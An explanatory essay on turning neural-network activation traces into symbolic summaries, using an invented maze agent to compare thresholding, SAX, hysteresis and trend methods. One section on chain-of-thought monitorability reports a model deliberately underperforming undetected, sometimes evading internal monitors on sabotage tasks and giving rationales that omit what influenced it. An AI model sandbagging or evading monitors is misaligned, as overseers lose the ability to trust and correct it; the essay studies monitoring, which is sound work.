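# Turning neural network activations over time into symbolic, checkable summaries of what an agent does

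## Activations as time series, and the idea of a checkable summary

An artificial neural network turns its input into output through intermediate numbers called activations. When a network controls an agent, a system that acts in an environment step by step, these numbers change from one step to the next. Recording one of them at every step produces a time series called an activation trace. Researchers can convert a trace into a few symbols (high or low, rising or falling, this before that) and combine the symbols into statements about the agent's behaviour. If the statements are exact enough, a computer can check whether further recordings contradict them.

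A small invented example shows the idea. An agent walks up a T-shaped maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with one arm to the left and one to the right. At step 3 a cue appears that points to the left arm. The agent goes forward and turns left at step 10. Two units of its network, the "memory unit" m and the "junction unit" j, have these activations:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
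|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | | | cue | | | | | | | left turn | | |
| m | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| j | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.15 |

Unit m jumps when the cue appears, stays high along the corridor and falls after the turn, so it seems to store the cue. Unit j rises as the agent approaches the junction, so it seems to detect the junction. The units' names already suggest these interpretations, and the activations don't fit them perfectly. Unit m dips to 0.58 at step 8, and unit j peaks at step 11, after the agent has already turned. We can't tell from one run whether either deviation matters.

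### Where the curves come from

The maze agent has a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, its hidden state h, from each step to the next. The update rule is

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

where x_t is the input at step t and f is a function that stays the same once training is over. In the simplest design f multiplies the old state and the new input by two tables of weights, adds a constant, and squeezes every number into a fixed range: h_t = σ(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b). A further function picks the action from h_t. Units m and j are two entries of h.

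In the maze, the cue is in the input only at step 3. If the turn at step 10 depends on the cue, something must carry the information across steps 4 to 9, and under this rule only h passes from step to step inside the network. So h must hold some trace of the cue all the way along the corridor, though not necessarily in one unit, or in the same unit throughout. The exception is that the agent could carry the information outside the network, by staying close to the left wall after the cue so that its position, which comes back to it in x_t, indicates what the cue was.

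Agents built on language models use that workaround all the time. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual architecture, the transformer, passes each token up through a stack of layers and outputs the next token at the top. Current frontier models have around 100 layers, according to *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. When a problem needs more computation than one pass allows, the model writes an intermediate result onto a scratchpad, called its chain of thought, and starts again at the bottom layer with that text as input. Later passes also use stored activations from earlier tokens, but the model could recompute all of those from the text, so it has no recurrent hidden state.

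The steps also differ. In the maze, each move corresponds to one update of h. A language-model agent may write several hundred tokens of reasoning and then a command for a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The step ends when the surrounding software has run the command and pasted the result back in as text. Every token has its own activations at every layer, so getting one value per agent step requires choosing how to combine the tokens' values. Suppose a signal reads 0.9 on 3 tokens out of 600 and 0 on the rest. Its maximum over the step is 0.9 and its mean is 0.0045, so whether a reader would call the step "high" or "low" depends on which is used.

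### What to record

Recording single neurons often works poorly, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things and a single property can be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore record combinations of neurons.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from the activations. For the maze, a researcher would collect hidden states from many runs, label each with the cue the agent had encountered, and fit weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 after a left cue and near 0 after a right one. Applying the probe at every step gives a curve that can replace m.

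A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns to convert each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild the original vector with little error. Each entry in the list is a feature, and its value over time is again a trace. People name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs on which each one is active, and their guesses may be wrong. A probe, by contrast, finds only the property someone chose to look for, and it can find that property even where the network doesn't use it.

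A newer kind of signal is based on how activations affect the model's output. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which has one vector for each word in the model's vocabulary at each layer. To compute these vectors, its developers measured how a small change in a layer's activation changes the network's final layer at later tokens, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Each vector represents the model's disposition to say that word eventually. Unlike a probe's training, this method ties the signal to something the model does. But an effect averaged over many contexts is not guaranteed to occur in a particular run.

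Some products already use signals taken from activations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists classifiers that run on activations among the safeguards the company added for GPT-5.6. These classifiers are built to detect misuse of the model for cyberattacks.

### The precedent in medicine

Doctors had too many time series to read long before neural network researchers did. *A framework for knowledge-based temporal abstraction* (Shahar, 1997) sets out a general method for turning time-stamped measurements into short statements, such as that a patient's liver enzymes fell for five months while he was recovering from hepatitis. The method uses four kinds of abstraction. A state abstraction classifies the value itself (a platelet count is LOW). A gradient abstraction keeps only the sign of the change (DECREASING), and a rate abstraction records how fast the value changes (FAST). A pattern abstraction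 combines several measurements in a specified temporal arrangement, such as one that doctors recognise as the quiet onset of a chronic disease.

All four carry over to the maze. A state becomes a level, such as "m is high at step 5", and a gradient becomes a trend, such as "j is increasing from step 7 to step 11". j's rate of change is 0.02 per step between steps 6 and 7 and 0.35 between steps 8 and 9. An example of a temporal pattern is "m goes high before j does, and the two overlap". Shahar also notes that any value can be classified, even skin colour, but a direction of change requires values with an order, and a rate requires meaningful differences between values. Activations are numbers, so all three are easy to compute, but it is less clear that a rise of 0.1 means the same near the middle of a unit's range as near its ceiling, where the squeezing function flattens out.

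Much of the method deals with joining separate readings into intervals, which are unbroken stretches during which a label such as LOW holds. A program may join two LOW haemoglobin readings from different days only if it has an estimate of how long haemoglobin stays low between measurements. This difficulty mostly disappears with an activation trace, which has a value at every step. The dependence on context is harder to remove. In Shahar's example, a different definition of LOW applies to blood glucose while insulin is acting. His system, RÉSUMÉ, took such definitions from specialists in each field, and he reports encouraging results in patient care under treatment protocols, the monitoring of children's growth, diabetes therapy and traffic control. The analogy with medicine is weakest here, because no specialist can give the normal range of unit m.

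Qualitative reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence research, arrived at similar symbols from physics. Its programs reason about continuous quantities without exact numbers, much as a person who sees heavy rain and a rising river can leave before the flood without knowing the water level in centimetres. They divide these quantities at landmarks, the values where a system's behaviour changes. The boiling point is a landmark for a pot of water because the water level, which was steady or sinking slowly, starts to drop fast once the water boils. The boundary between "low" and "high" for an activation should likewise sit where the agent's behaviour changes, which need not be at a round number.

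In reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, "temporal abstraction" instead refers to actions that last many steps, such as "walk to the junction".

Later work applied the idea to networks and agents. Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, explain the decisions of recurrent networks with formulas of temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes earlier systems that assemble summaries of an agent's behaviour from the outputs of yes-or-no classifiers, and another that extracts a state machine, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. The formal part of such work is easier than finding features that people understand. Temporal formulas are readable only when their features mean something to people, as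 *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) points out. For example, "m goes high before j" is exact, but readers can't interpret it until somebody has established what m and j track.

### Checkable, with fidelity, and faithful

A summary is a set of symbolic statements offered as an account of an agent's behaviour. It is checkable if a defined procedure could show it to be false. "The agent remembers the cue" is not checkable as it stands, because nothing specifies what would count as evidence against it. This rule is checkable: at the first step where j exceeds 0.5, the agent's next move is a left turn if m also exceeds 0.5, and a right turn if it does not. In the recorded run, j first exceeds 0.5 at step 9, when m is 0.62, and the agent turns left at step 10. A right turn at step 10 would have contradicted the rule.

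How good the rule is depends on its purpose. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that the literature uses both "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for how well an explanation captures a model's true behaviour. It helps to give the two words separate meanings. Fidelity is how often the summary predicts what the network does, while faithfulness is whether the summary names what the network uses to produce its behaviour.

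*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines fidelity as the fraction of examples on which the explanation and the model agree. It defines a second version as the probability of agreement on an example drawn from a given distribution. That probability depends on the distribution, so a score from one set of mazes may not hold in mazes with longer corridors. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) distinguishes fidelity, which measures agreement with the model's output, from accuracy, which measures agreement with the right answer. If the maze agent goes the wrong way in one run out of ten, a good summary predicts those wrong turns too. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) argues that a summary that does better at the task than the agent is a bad one for anyone who plans to keep using the agent, because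 it hides the agent's limits.

A rule can have high fidelity and still be completely unfaithful. Suppose an engineer records 200 runs, half with a left cue and half with a right one, and the rule about m and j predicts the turn in 194 of them, for a fidelity of 0.97. Suppose also that another unit, n, rises and falls with m in all 200 runs, that the turn depends on n, and that m has no outgoing connections. The rule is then wrong about how the agent works, because removing m would not change any turn. More recordings of the same sort would not expose the mistake, but an intervention would. If the engineer holds m at zero from step 4 onwards, the agent still turns left. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) makes the same point about single decisions. An explanation can allow a reader to derive the correct decision and still leave out features that the model used.

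### Why written reasoning may not be enough

Reading activations can seem needlessly indirect when an agent writes out its reasoning in English. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

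The chain of thought is becoming a weaker source of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and on certain sabotage tasks it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI also says that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent text. It still wants auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

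The decline also appears when nobody has asked the model to hide anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads Astra's chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer. Averaged over the tests, this monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap narrowed among longer chains, but in two test environments it persisted even there. In those environments, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change. As with unit m, the explanation fit the answer but omitted what had influenced it.

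In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as the models grow more capable. They studied two proxies for monitorability, which they call imperfect: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the one it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over the chain it writes. Astra uses a looped transformer, an architecture that sends activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Several outside safety experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were alarmed less by the effect on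 Astra's own reasoning than by the precedent, because they feared other companies might take the design further until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps.

OpenAI names activation monitoring as one of the other routes. Its advantage is that a model always produces activations when it answers, even if its chain of thought is empty. But activations are hard to read, because each intermediate result is a vector of thousands of numbers. *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes the science of reading such vectors as still in its infancy.

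## Levels: when a value counts as high or low

In the rule about the maze agent, both units count as high above 0.5, and nothing so far justifies that number. If the boundary for j were 0.6 instead, j would first go high at step 10 rather than step 9. The rule would predict a left turn at step 11, but the agent has already turned by then, so the run would contradict the rule instead of supporting it.

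A level is a symbol for the range a value lies in. To define levels for a signal, a researcher chooses an ordered alphabet, such as low < middle < high, and a list of cut points β₁ < β₂ < … that separate neighbouring symbols. A value v gets the i-th symbol if

β_{i−1} ≤ v < β_i

where β₀ is minus infinity and the last boundary is plus infinity, so k symbols need k − 1 cut points. A larger value never gets a lower symbol, but distances disappear. With a single cut at 0.5, the values 0.49 and 0.51 get different symbols, while 0.51 and 0.99 get the same one.

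### Five ways to choose the cuts

The simplest choice is a fixed threshold, such as 0.5 for the activations of m and j, which lie between 0 and 1. However, the rest of the network multiplies m by a weight and adds the result to other terms, so passing 0.5 has no special effect. A fixed threshold makes sense only if there is an outside reason for choosing the number and the number means the same thing in every run.

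A quantile cut puts a fixed share of the recorded values on each side. The median of m is 0.665, so m counts as low at steps 8 and 9, in the middle of the stretch where it seems to store the cue. The cut also makes little sense for j, the junction unit. Its median is 0.10, so it counts as high at step 7, when its activation is 0.11 and the junction is still some way off. Quantile cuts suit signals that spend equal time at each level, unlike a detector for something rare.

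Clustering groups values that are close together. The k-means clustering algorithm assigns each value to the nearest cluster mean, recomputes the means, and repeats until nothing changes. With two clusters, it finds means of 0.12 and 0.73 for m, which puts the cut halfway between them at 0.42. This works well because m has no values between 0.22 and 0.58. But k-means would also return two clusters for values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the researcher has to supply the number of clusters. *Discretization of Time Series Data* (2005) describes a method for biological data that also chooses the number of levels.

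Fixed thresholds, quantiles and clustering ignore the order of the steps, so shuffling the 12 steps would not move their cuts. Persist, which Fabian Mörchen and Alfred Ultsch published in 2005, uses the order by favouring cuts that produce lasting symbols. For each symbol, it compares how often the symbol occurs overall with how often an occurrence is followed by another. With a cut at 0.5, m is high on 67% of steps, and after a high step the next one is high 88% of the time. With a cut at 0.6, the dip at step 8 interrupts the high stretch and the figures are 58% and 71%, so the difference is smaller. Persist converts the difference into a score (a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, negative when the symbol follows itself less often than chance), averages over the symbols and searches for the cuts with the highest average. For m, any single cut between 0.22 and 0.58 gives the highest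 average. Persist works well for a unit that holds a memory but badly for one that fires for one step when a cue appears, because such a unit is never high twice in a row.

The fifth option is to choose the cut that best predicts an action. In the 200 invented runs of the previous section, the rule about m and j predicted 194 turns correctly. Suppose the six failures were all left turns, with m between 0.45 and 0.50 when j went high, and m was below 0.30 before every right turn. Lowering the cut on m to 0.4 would then raise the rule's fidelity from 0.97 to 1. This option comes closest to the landmarks of qualitative reasoning, which mark where a system's behaviour changes. It needs runs with both outcomes, and new runs to test the cut, because the old ones were used to choose it. It also doesn't improve faithfulness, because m has no outgoing connections in that example, so the agent doesn't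 use it however well the cut predicts the turns.

| Method | Cut on m | Steps where m is high | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0.5 | 3–10 | The number has a meaning of its own |
| Median | 0.665 | 3–7 and 10 | Both levels are equally common |
| Two clusters | 0.42 | 3–10 | Values bunch around two centres |
| Persist | anywhere from 0.22 to 0.58 | 3–10 | The levels last for several steps |
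| Prediction of the turn | needs many runs | depends on the runs | The turn is what the summary should explain |

Three of the methods give the same symbols for m because its values have a gap. Any cut inside that gap gives the same result, but many signals have no such gap.

### SAX, step by step

The best-known recipe for turning a time series into letters is symbolic aggregate approximation, or SAX. Lin, Keogh and colleagues (2007), in *Experiencing SAX*, present it as a way to search and compare large collections of series quickly. It has four steps:

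1. Subtract the series' mean from every value and divide by its standard deviation. The new series has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Divide the series into equal segments and replace each segment by its average.
3. Take cut points that divide the area under a standard bell curve into equal parts. For three letters they are −0.43 and 0.43. For four they are −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
4. Give each segment the letter of the range its average falls in, and join the letters into a word.

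Unit m has a mean of 0.527 and a standard deviation of 0.300. Four segments of three steps, with the letters a (low), b (middle) and c (high), give this result:

| Steps | Mean of m | Score | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.293 | −0.78 | a |
| 4–6 | 0.803 | 0.92 | c |
| 7–9 | 0.647 | 0.40 | b |
| 10–12 | 0.363 | −0.55 | a |

The word is "acba", which stands for low, high, middle, low. It is an accurate rough outline of the trace, but it leaves out the most important event. When the cue arrives at step 3, m jumps from 0.12 to 0.71, but step 3 shares a segment with two low steps, and the whole segment gets an a. Someone who had only the word would conclude that m went high at step 4, after the cue had gone.

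The error comes from where the segments begin. With six segments of two steps, the word is "acccca". The first c covers steps 3 and 4, so the rise coincides with the cue. The b also disappears. In "acba", the third segment scored 0.40, just below the cut at 0.43. A reading of 0.62 instead of 0.58 at step 8 would have changed the word to "acca".

Two almost equal values can get different letters if they fall on either side of a cut. This does little harm for search, which is the purpose Lin and colleagues had in mind. They define a distance between words that is never larger than the distance between the original series, so a search that discards distant words cannot discard a true match. To keep that guarantee, they have to count neighbouring letters as distance zero, which puts "acba" and "acca" at distance zero. But the difference matters in a written summary, because "The memory weakened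 before the junction" follows from "acba" but not from "acca".

The normalisation in the first step also causes two problems. The first is that a letter depends on the rest of the run. Suppose the corridor were 12 steps longer and m stayed at 0.78 for the extra stretch. The mean would rise to 0.653 and the standard deviation would fall to 0.247. The score for the activation of 0.74 at step 7, taken by itself, would drop from 0.71 to 0.35, and its letter would change from c to b, even though the activation was the same. The second problem is that normalisation stretches small variations across the whole alphabet, even if a unit only varies between 0.01 and 0.03. Using one mean and one standard deviation from many runs avoids the first problem. For the second, the researcher has to set a minimum range below which a unit gets no letters.

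The method also assumes that values follow a bell curve. Lin and colleagues checked stretches of 128 values from eight series and found them close to normally distributed. They argue that where the assumption fails, searches become slightly slower but remain correct, in the sense that the distance guarantee still holds. That guarantee doesn't cover whether a letter picks out a real condition of the system. Unit m's values are nothing like a bell curve, with four at the bottom and eight at the top, and the middle letter's range covers mostly the empty space between them.

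Le Naour, Agoua and colleagues (2023) note in *Interpretable time series neural representation for classification purposes* that different curves can also produce the same letters, so a reader can't reconstruct the pattern behind a word. In the maze, a first segment of 0.05, 0.12, 0.71, where a memory forms, gets the same letter as 0.71, 0.12, 0.05, where the memory would be fading. They instead use a neural network that learns its own alphabet of short patterns and can decode each symbol back into a curve. On average, it classified better than other interpretable methods.

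### Do symbols help or hurt a classifier?

Replacing a series' raw values with symbols discards detail but can still improve classification. In *Improving DNNs for time-series classification using state and gradient abstraction-based preprocessing*, Itzhak, Tal and colleagues (2025) converted series into the kind of state and gradient symbols that Shahar defined for medicine. They compared convolutional and recurrent networks trained on these symbols with networks trained on standardised raw values. On 128 datasets with one variable, the symbols gave significantly better predictions on all seven quality measures. On 13 datasets with several variables, they gave a better AUC-ROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

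This result is encouraging for symbols in general, but it only weakly supports using them to summarize activations. Itzhak and colleagues used symbols because measured data contain errors, missing values and irregular gaps, and a small error may not change a coarse symbol. Activation traces are exact and complete, so there is less for symbols to correct. Symbols could also have an advantage across a large collection of datasets and still do worse on some of them.

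Muhammad Fuad (2016) warns in *Variable-chromosome-length genetic algorithm for time series discretization* that SAX's bell-curve assumption can lead to high classification errors. He replaces the standard cut points with ones found by a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines and alters the better candidates. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023) note in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series* that SAX loses small changes, so data in which these matter need a large alphabet. They still report performance similar to their baseline when they simplified the data of a transformer that classifies time series. In the maze, m's dip at step 8 may be noise that a summary should drop or a sign that the memory is failing, and we can't tell which from classification scores on other data.

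### When a misplaced cut changes the dynamics

The errors described so far are losses of precision, such as a symbol starting a step late or covering two different curves. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow until they dominate, a badly placed cut between levels can also change the rules the symbols follow.

The standard example is the tent map, which takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns 2x if x is at most ½ and 2(1 − x) otherwise. Applying it repeatedly produces a time series. With a cut at ½, every possible sequence of lows and highs occurs, and the sequence is as random as a series of coin flips. Yet the symbols lose no information, because an endless sequence of them identifies the exact starting point. A partition is called a generating partition if each symbol sequence corresponds to only one trajectory.

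If the cut moves to 0.45, the starting values 0.48 and 0.52 are both high. The map sends both to 0.96, after which the two series are identical. The two trajectories therefore have the same symbols forever, whereas the cut at ½ would have separated them at the first symbol. With a cut at 0.75, a low follows every high, because any value above 0.75 leads to one below 0.5. An observer could report this as a law of the system, and it would be true, but only for that definition of "high".

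Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, measured the damage. They used topological entropy, which is the rate at which the number of different symbol sequences grows with their length:

h = lim sup (ln N_n) / n

where N_n is the number of different sequences of length n. With the cut at ½ all 2ⁿ sequences occur, so h = ln 2, about 0.69. With the cut at either end of the range only one symbol ever appears and h = 0. It would be natural to expect a smooth decline in between. Bollt and colleagues computed h for 1,024 positions of the cut and found an irregular staircase that goes up as well as down, so a cut further from ½ can come out better than a closer one.

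The reason is that patterns vanish and return as the cut moves. With the cut at 0.375, the pattern low-high-high-high-low is possible, as in 0.36, 0.72, 0.56, 0.88, 0.24. With the cut at 0.3125, no starting point produces it. With the cut at 0.25, it is possible again with different values, as in 0.13, 0.26, 0.52, 0.96, 0.08. Bollt and colleagues found similar irregular curves for the Hénon map, a chaotic system with two variables, and for recordings of an oscillating chemical reaction. They conclude that interpreting threshold crossings requires extreme caution.

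Apparent memory is just as sensitive to where the cut is placed, which matters when measuring how long an agent remembers something. Cafaro, Lord and colleagues (2015), in *Causation entropy from symbolic representations of dynamical systems*, measured how many past symbols help to predict the next one in the tent map. They found 0 with the cut at 0.5, 3 at 0.444, 4 at 0.47 and 5 at 0.516. Each value in the tent map fully determines the next, but the symbols seem unrelated to each other when the cut is at 0.5, the only cut that preserves all the information. Adding more cuts does not reliably fix the problem. Cafaro and colleagues found that an extra cut at an arbitrary place could lengthen the apparent memory, shorten it or leave it unchanged, with no visible pattern.

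A generating partition usually can't be found for a neural network. According to *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (2026), mathematicians have proved that one exists only in the case of hyperbolic systems, roughly those that stretch and squeeze their states in a uniform way; for other systems, existence is unproven. *Estimating good discrete partitions from observed data* adds that none truly exists once there is noise, although its algorithm can estimate a good one from data alone. Even for the Hénon map, which has only two variables, the conjectured boundary is a complicated zigzag. A cut on one unit is a flat slice through a hidden state that may have hundreds of dimensions, and the agent's state also receives new input at every step.

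A summary only has to preserve what its statements are about, such as which way the agent will turn, not the whole trajectory. A unit that stores a cue also has to hold its value against small disturbances, while the tent map doubles them at every step. The tent map is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical trained agent. Researchers can check how close a given signal comes to that case by moving the cut and recomputing the summary. For m, the summary stays the same for any cut between 0.22 and 0.58. At 0.6, the dip at step 8 splits one high stretch into two, though a separate, lower cut for leaving the high level (hysteresis) would keep the stretch whole. If a claim about an agent's memory holds only for cuts between 0.49 and 0.51, it probably reflects the choice of cut more than the agent. Methods that extract state machines avoid single-unit cuts by dividing the whole hidden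 state at once, sometimes with learned boundaries.

### Which signal deserves a level

A well-placed threshold between high and low is of little use if a high value has no single meaning, as with a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason neurons become polysemantic is that a network may have to represent more properties than it has neurons, and properties that seldom occur together can share a neuron without much confusion.

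Suppose that m responds to a wall on the agent's left as well as to the cue:

m = 0.7 × cue + 0.6 × wall

where cue and wall are each 1 when present and 0 when absent. With a cut at 0.5, "m is high" now means that the agent has seen a left cue, or is beside a wall, or both. A finer alphabet won't help much, because 0.6 and 0.7 are so close that small fluctuations would mix them up. But suppose that another unit, q, responds only to the wall, with q = 0.6 × wall. Then m − q = 0.7 × cue, and a cut at 0.35 on this difference separates the runs with a left cue from those without one. The information was in the network all along, in a combination of units instead of in a single one.

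A probe can learn the difference m − q. The level of its output has a meaning from the start because a person chose the label. It also has a natural threshold of 0.5, where the probe rates a left cue and a right cue as equally likely. That estimate depends on the training data. If half of the training runs had a left cue but only one in ten does later, an output of 0.5 overstates the chance of a left cue. The label can also be narrower than what the probe has learned. If agents in the training runs always drifted towards the left wall after a left cue, a probe for the cue might detect closeness to the wall instead. Only runs in which an agent sees a left cue without drifting left, or drifts left without seeing one, would show the difference.

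For sparse autoencoder features, zero is the natural threshold between "inactive" and "active". Training tends to produce features that each account for one recurring ingredient of the activations, but it does not guarantee that each feature has a single meaning. A larger autoencoder may also split a broad feature such as "left cue" into narrower ones, such as "left cue, near the start" and "left cue, near the junction". Each narrow feature would then become inactive while the agent still remembers the cue, so only the level of their sum would describe the memory.

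Zero can also be too low a cut. If someone named a feature "left cue" after seeing only examples with values above 5, a value of 0.3 counts as active under the zero cut, but nobody has checked that the name applies there. The cut belongs at the lowest value at which the name still applies, which can be found by looking at examples from the whole range, including weak ones.

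## Edges, trends and durations: when something changed

A level describes a signal at a single step, but an account of what an agent did also has to record when the signal changes. The simplest way to do this is to mark edges, the steps at which the level changes. Let s_t be the level at step t of a signal that is either low or high. The signal has a rising edge at t when s_{t−1} is low and s_t is high, and a falling edge at t when s_{t−1} is high and s_t is low. A high interval runs from a rising edge up to but not including the next falling edge, and its duration is the number of steps it contains.

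With one threshold at 0.5, unit m of the maze agent has a rising edge at step 3 and a falling edge at step 11, so its high interval lasts 8 steps. With one threshold at 0.6, it has two rising edges (steps 3 and 9) and two falling edges (steps 8 and 11), because the activation dips from 0.74 to 0.58 at step 8 and then rises to 0.62. Someone who saw only these edges would conclude that the agent forgot the cue just before the junction and remembered it one step later. Edges are more sensitive than levels to such a dip, which changes the level at 1 of 12 steps but doubles the number of edges.

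### Removing false edges, and the delay it costs

With hysteresis thresholds of 0.6 for entering the high level and 0.4 for leaving it, the rule is

s_t = high if v_t ≥ 0.6, low if v_t < 0.4, and s_{t−1} otherwise

The dip to 0.58 stays above 0.4, so m now has one rising edge (step 3) and one falling edge (step 11). But a slow fall now registers late. If m lost 0.05 per step from 0.79, it would pass 0.6 on the fourth step and 0.4 only on the eighth. For the four steps in between, the summary would describe a fading memory as intact. The same value can also get different symbols, since 0.5 counts as high on the way down and low on the way up.

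A minimum-duration rule deletes every interval shorter than d steps and merges its neighbours. With a threshold of 0.6 and d = 2, the one-step low interval at step 8 disappears, which again leaves edges at steps 3 and 11. A program can apply the rule immediately to a finished recording, but a monitor running alongside the agent has to wait d − 1 more steps to see whether a change lasts, so it would not report m's fall at step 11 until step 12. The rule also deletes real events if they are short. Unit j is above 0.6 only at steps 10 and 11, so with d = 3 the junction would disappear from the summary.

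Smoothing averages neighbouring values before thresholding. Replacing each value with the mean of itself and the two before it removes the dip but moves m's rising edge from step 3 to step 5. Averaging over the previous, current and next steps instead moves the rising edge to step 4 and the falling edge to step 10, so the memory seems to end at the moment of the turn, when m is actually 0.79.

Exponential smoothing keeps a running average:

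h_t = λ h_{t−1} + (1 − λ) v_t

λ is between 0 and 1, and a larger λ gives the past more weight. Starting from h_0 = 0, m's edges are at steps 4 and 11 with λ = 0.5, and at steps 10 and 11 with λ = 0.8. With λ = 0.8, the memory therefore seems to form at the turn, seven steps after the cue. After a sudden jump, the average takes ln 0.5 / ln λ steps to move halfway to the new value, which is about 3 steps for λ = 0.8 and 69 for λ = 0.99.

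Change-point detection divides the series into segments, each with its own mean, without needing a threshold. It picks the division that minimizes the total squared error plus a penalty for each change. With a single mean for the whole run, m's squared error is 1.08. Changes at steps 3 and 11 reduce it to 0.07, and two more changes around the dip would reduce it by only another 0.05. Any penalty from 0.03 to 0.5 therefore gives the same two changes.

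This method needs the whole run. The cumulative sum test, a version for live use, adds up how far the values exceed a reference value and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. With a reference of 0.4 and a limit of 0.5, the sum for m is 0.31 at step 3 and 0.74 at step 4, so the alarm comes one step after the cue. A limit of 1 would delay the alarm to step 5 but produce fewer false alarms.

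| Method | Rising edges of m | Falling edges of m | Extra wait for a live monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 0.6 | 3 and 9 | 8 and 11 | none |
| Hysteresis, 0.6 and 0.4 | 3 | 11 | none |
| Minimum duration of 2 steps | 3 | 11 | one step |
| Mean of the last 3 steps | 5 | 11 | none |
| Mean of the previous, current and next step | 4 | 10 | one step |
| Exponential smoothing, λ = 0.5 | 4 | 11 | none |
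| Exponential smoothing, λ = 0.8 | 10 | 11 | none |
| Change points | 3 | 11 | until the run ends |

Hysteresis works best on this trace because m falls from 0.79 to 0.22 in one step. On a signal that fades slowly, change-point detection would locate the fall more accurately.

### Trends

The simplest rule for assigning a trend compares each value with the previous one. The signal is increasing if it rose by more than a tolerance ε, decreasing if it fell by more than ε, and steady otherwise. With ε = 0.1, m is steady from step 5 to step 7, although three small drops after step 4 lower it by 0.09 in total. With ε = 0, every tiny fluctuation counts as a trend.

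Fitting a straight line through several steps avoids both problems. Over steps 4 to 8, m falls by 0.056 per step on average. With any threshold up to 0.58, all five steps count as high, so only the trend shows that the memory is weakening. But fitting the line over more steps makes the trend slower to react. Unit m recovers at steps 9 and 10, then collapses at step 11. The line through the latest five steps still slopes down at step 10, so a five-step trend never shows the recovery.

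Trends also help with signals that change gradually. Unit m jumps from 0.12 to 0.71 at step 3, so its rising edge is at that step for every threshold in between. Unit j climbs over several steps, so its rising edge depends on the threshold and is at step 8 for 0.15, step 9 for 0.5 and step 10 for 0.6. An increasing trend describes unit j better than any single edge.

### When does an edge mark an event in the world?

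Unit m's first edge falls on the step where the cue appears, but this is weak evidence of a connection because such a match can easily happen by chance. Suppose a researcher accepts a match whenever an edge lies within one step of an event. With a single threshold at 0.6, m has four edges, and 9 of the 12 steps are within one step of an edge, so an event at a random step would match 75% of the time. With hysteresis, m has only two edges, but a random event would still match half the time.

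The evidence becomes stronger over many runs in which the cue appears at different steps. If the edge moves with the cue, m isn't simply counting steps. The researcher also has to count cues without an edge and edges without a cue. Even if cues and edges match perfectly, other events could explain the edge if they always happen together with the cue.

*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with agents that play StarCraft II battles. Each agent's recurrent network has 16 slots called concepts. For each slot, the network computes a "present" vector and an "absent" vector, and mixes them according to a number p between 0 and 1. The researchers did not specify what the slots should stand for. They labelled them afterwards by measuring how strongly each slot affects a reconstruction of each part of the agent's observation, then matching every part to a slot of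 its own. For example, they labelled concept 2 "enemy unit 1".

Sun and colleagues followed this concept in one agent through one battle. The concept's activation drops sharply (a falling edge) at step 64, when enemy 1 dies, and stays lower until the end. But a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the enemy is dead, because the activation also declines between about steps 15 and 30, while the enemy is alive and moving away, and recovers when the enemy is near. "Enemy 1 is close" fits the whole trace better than "enemy 1 is alive", and "there is something here to fight" may fit it too.

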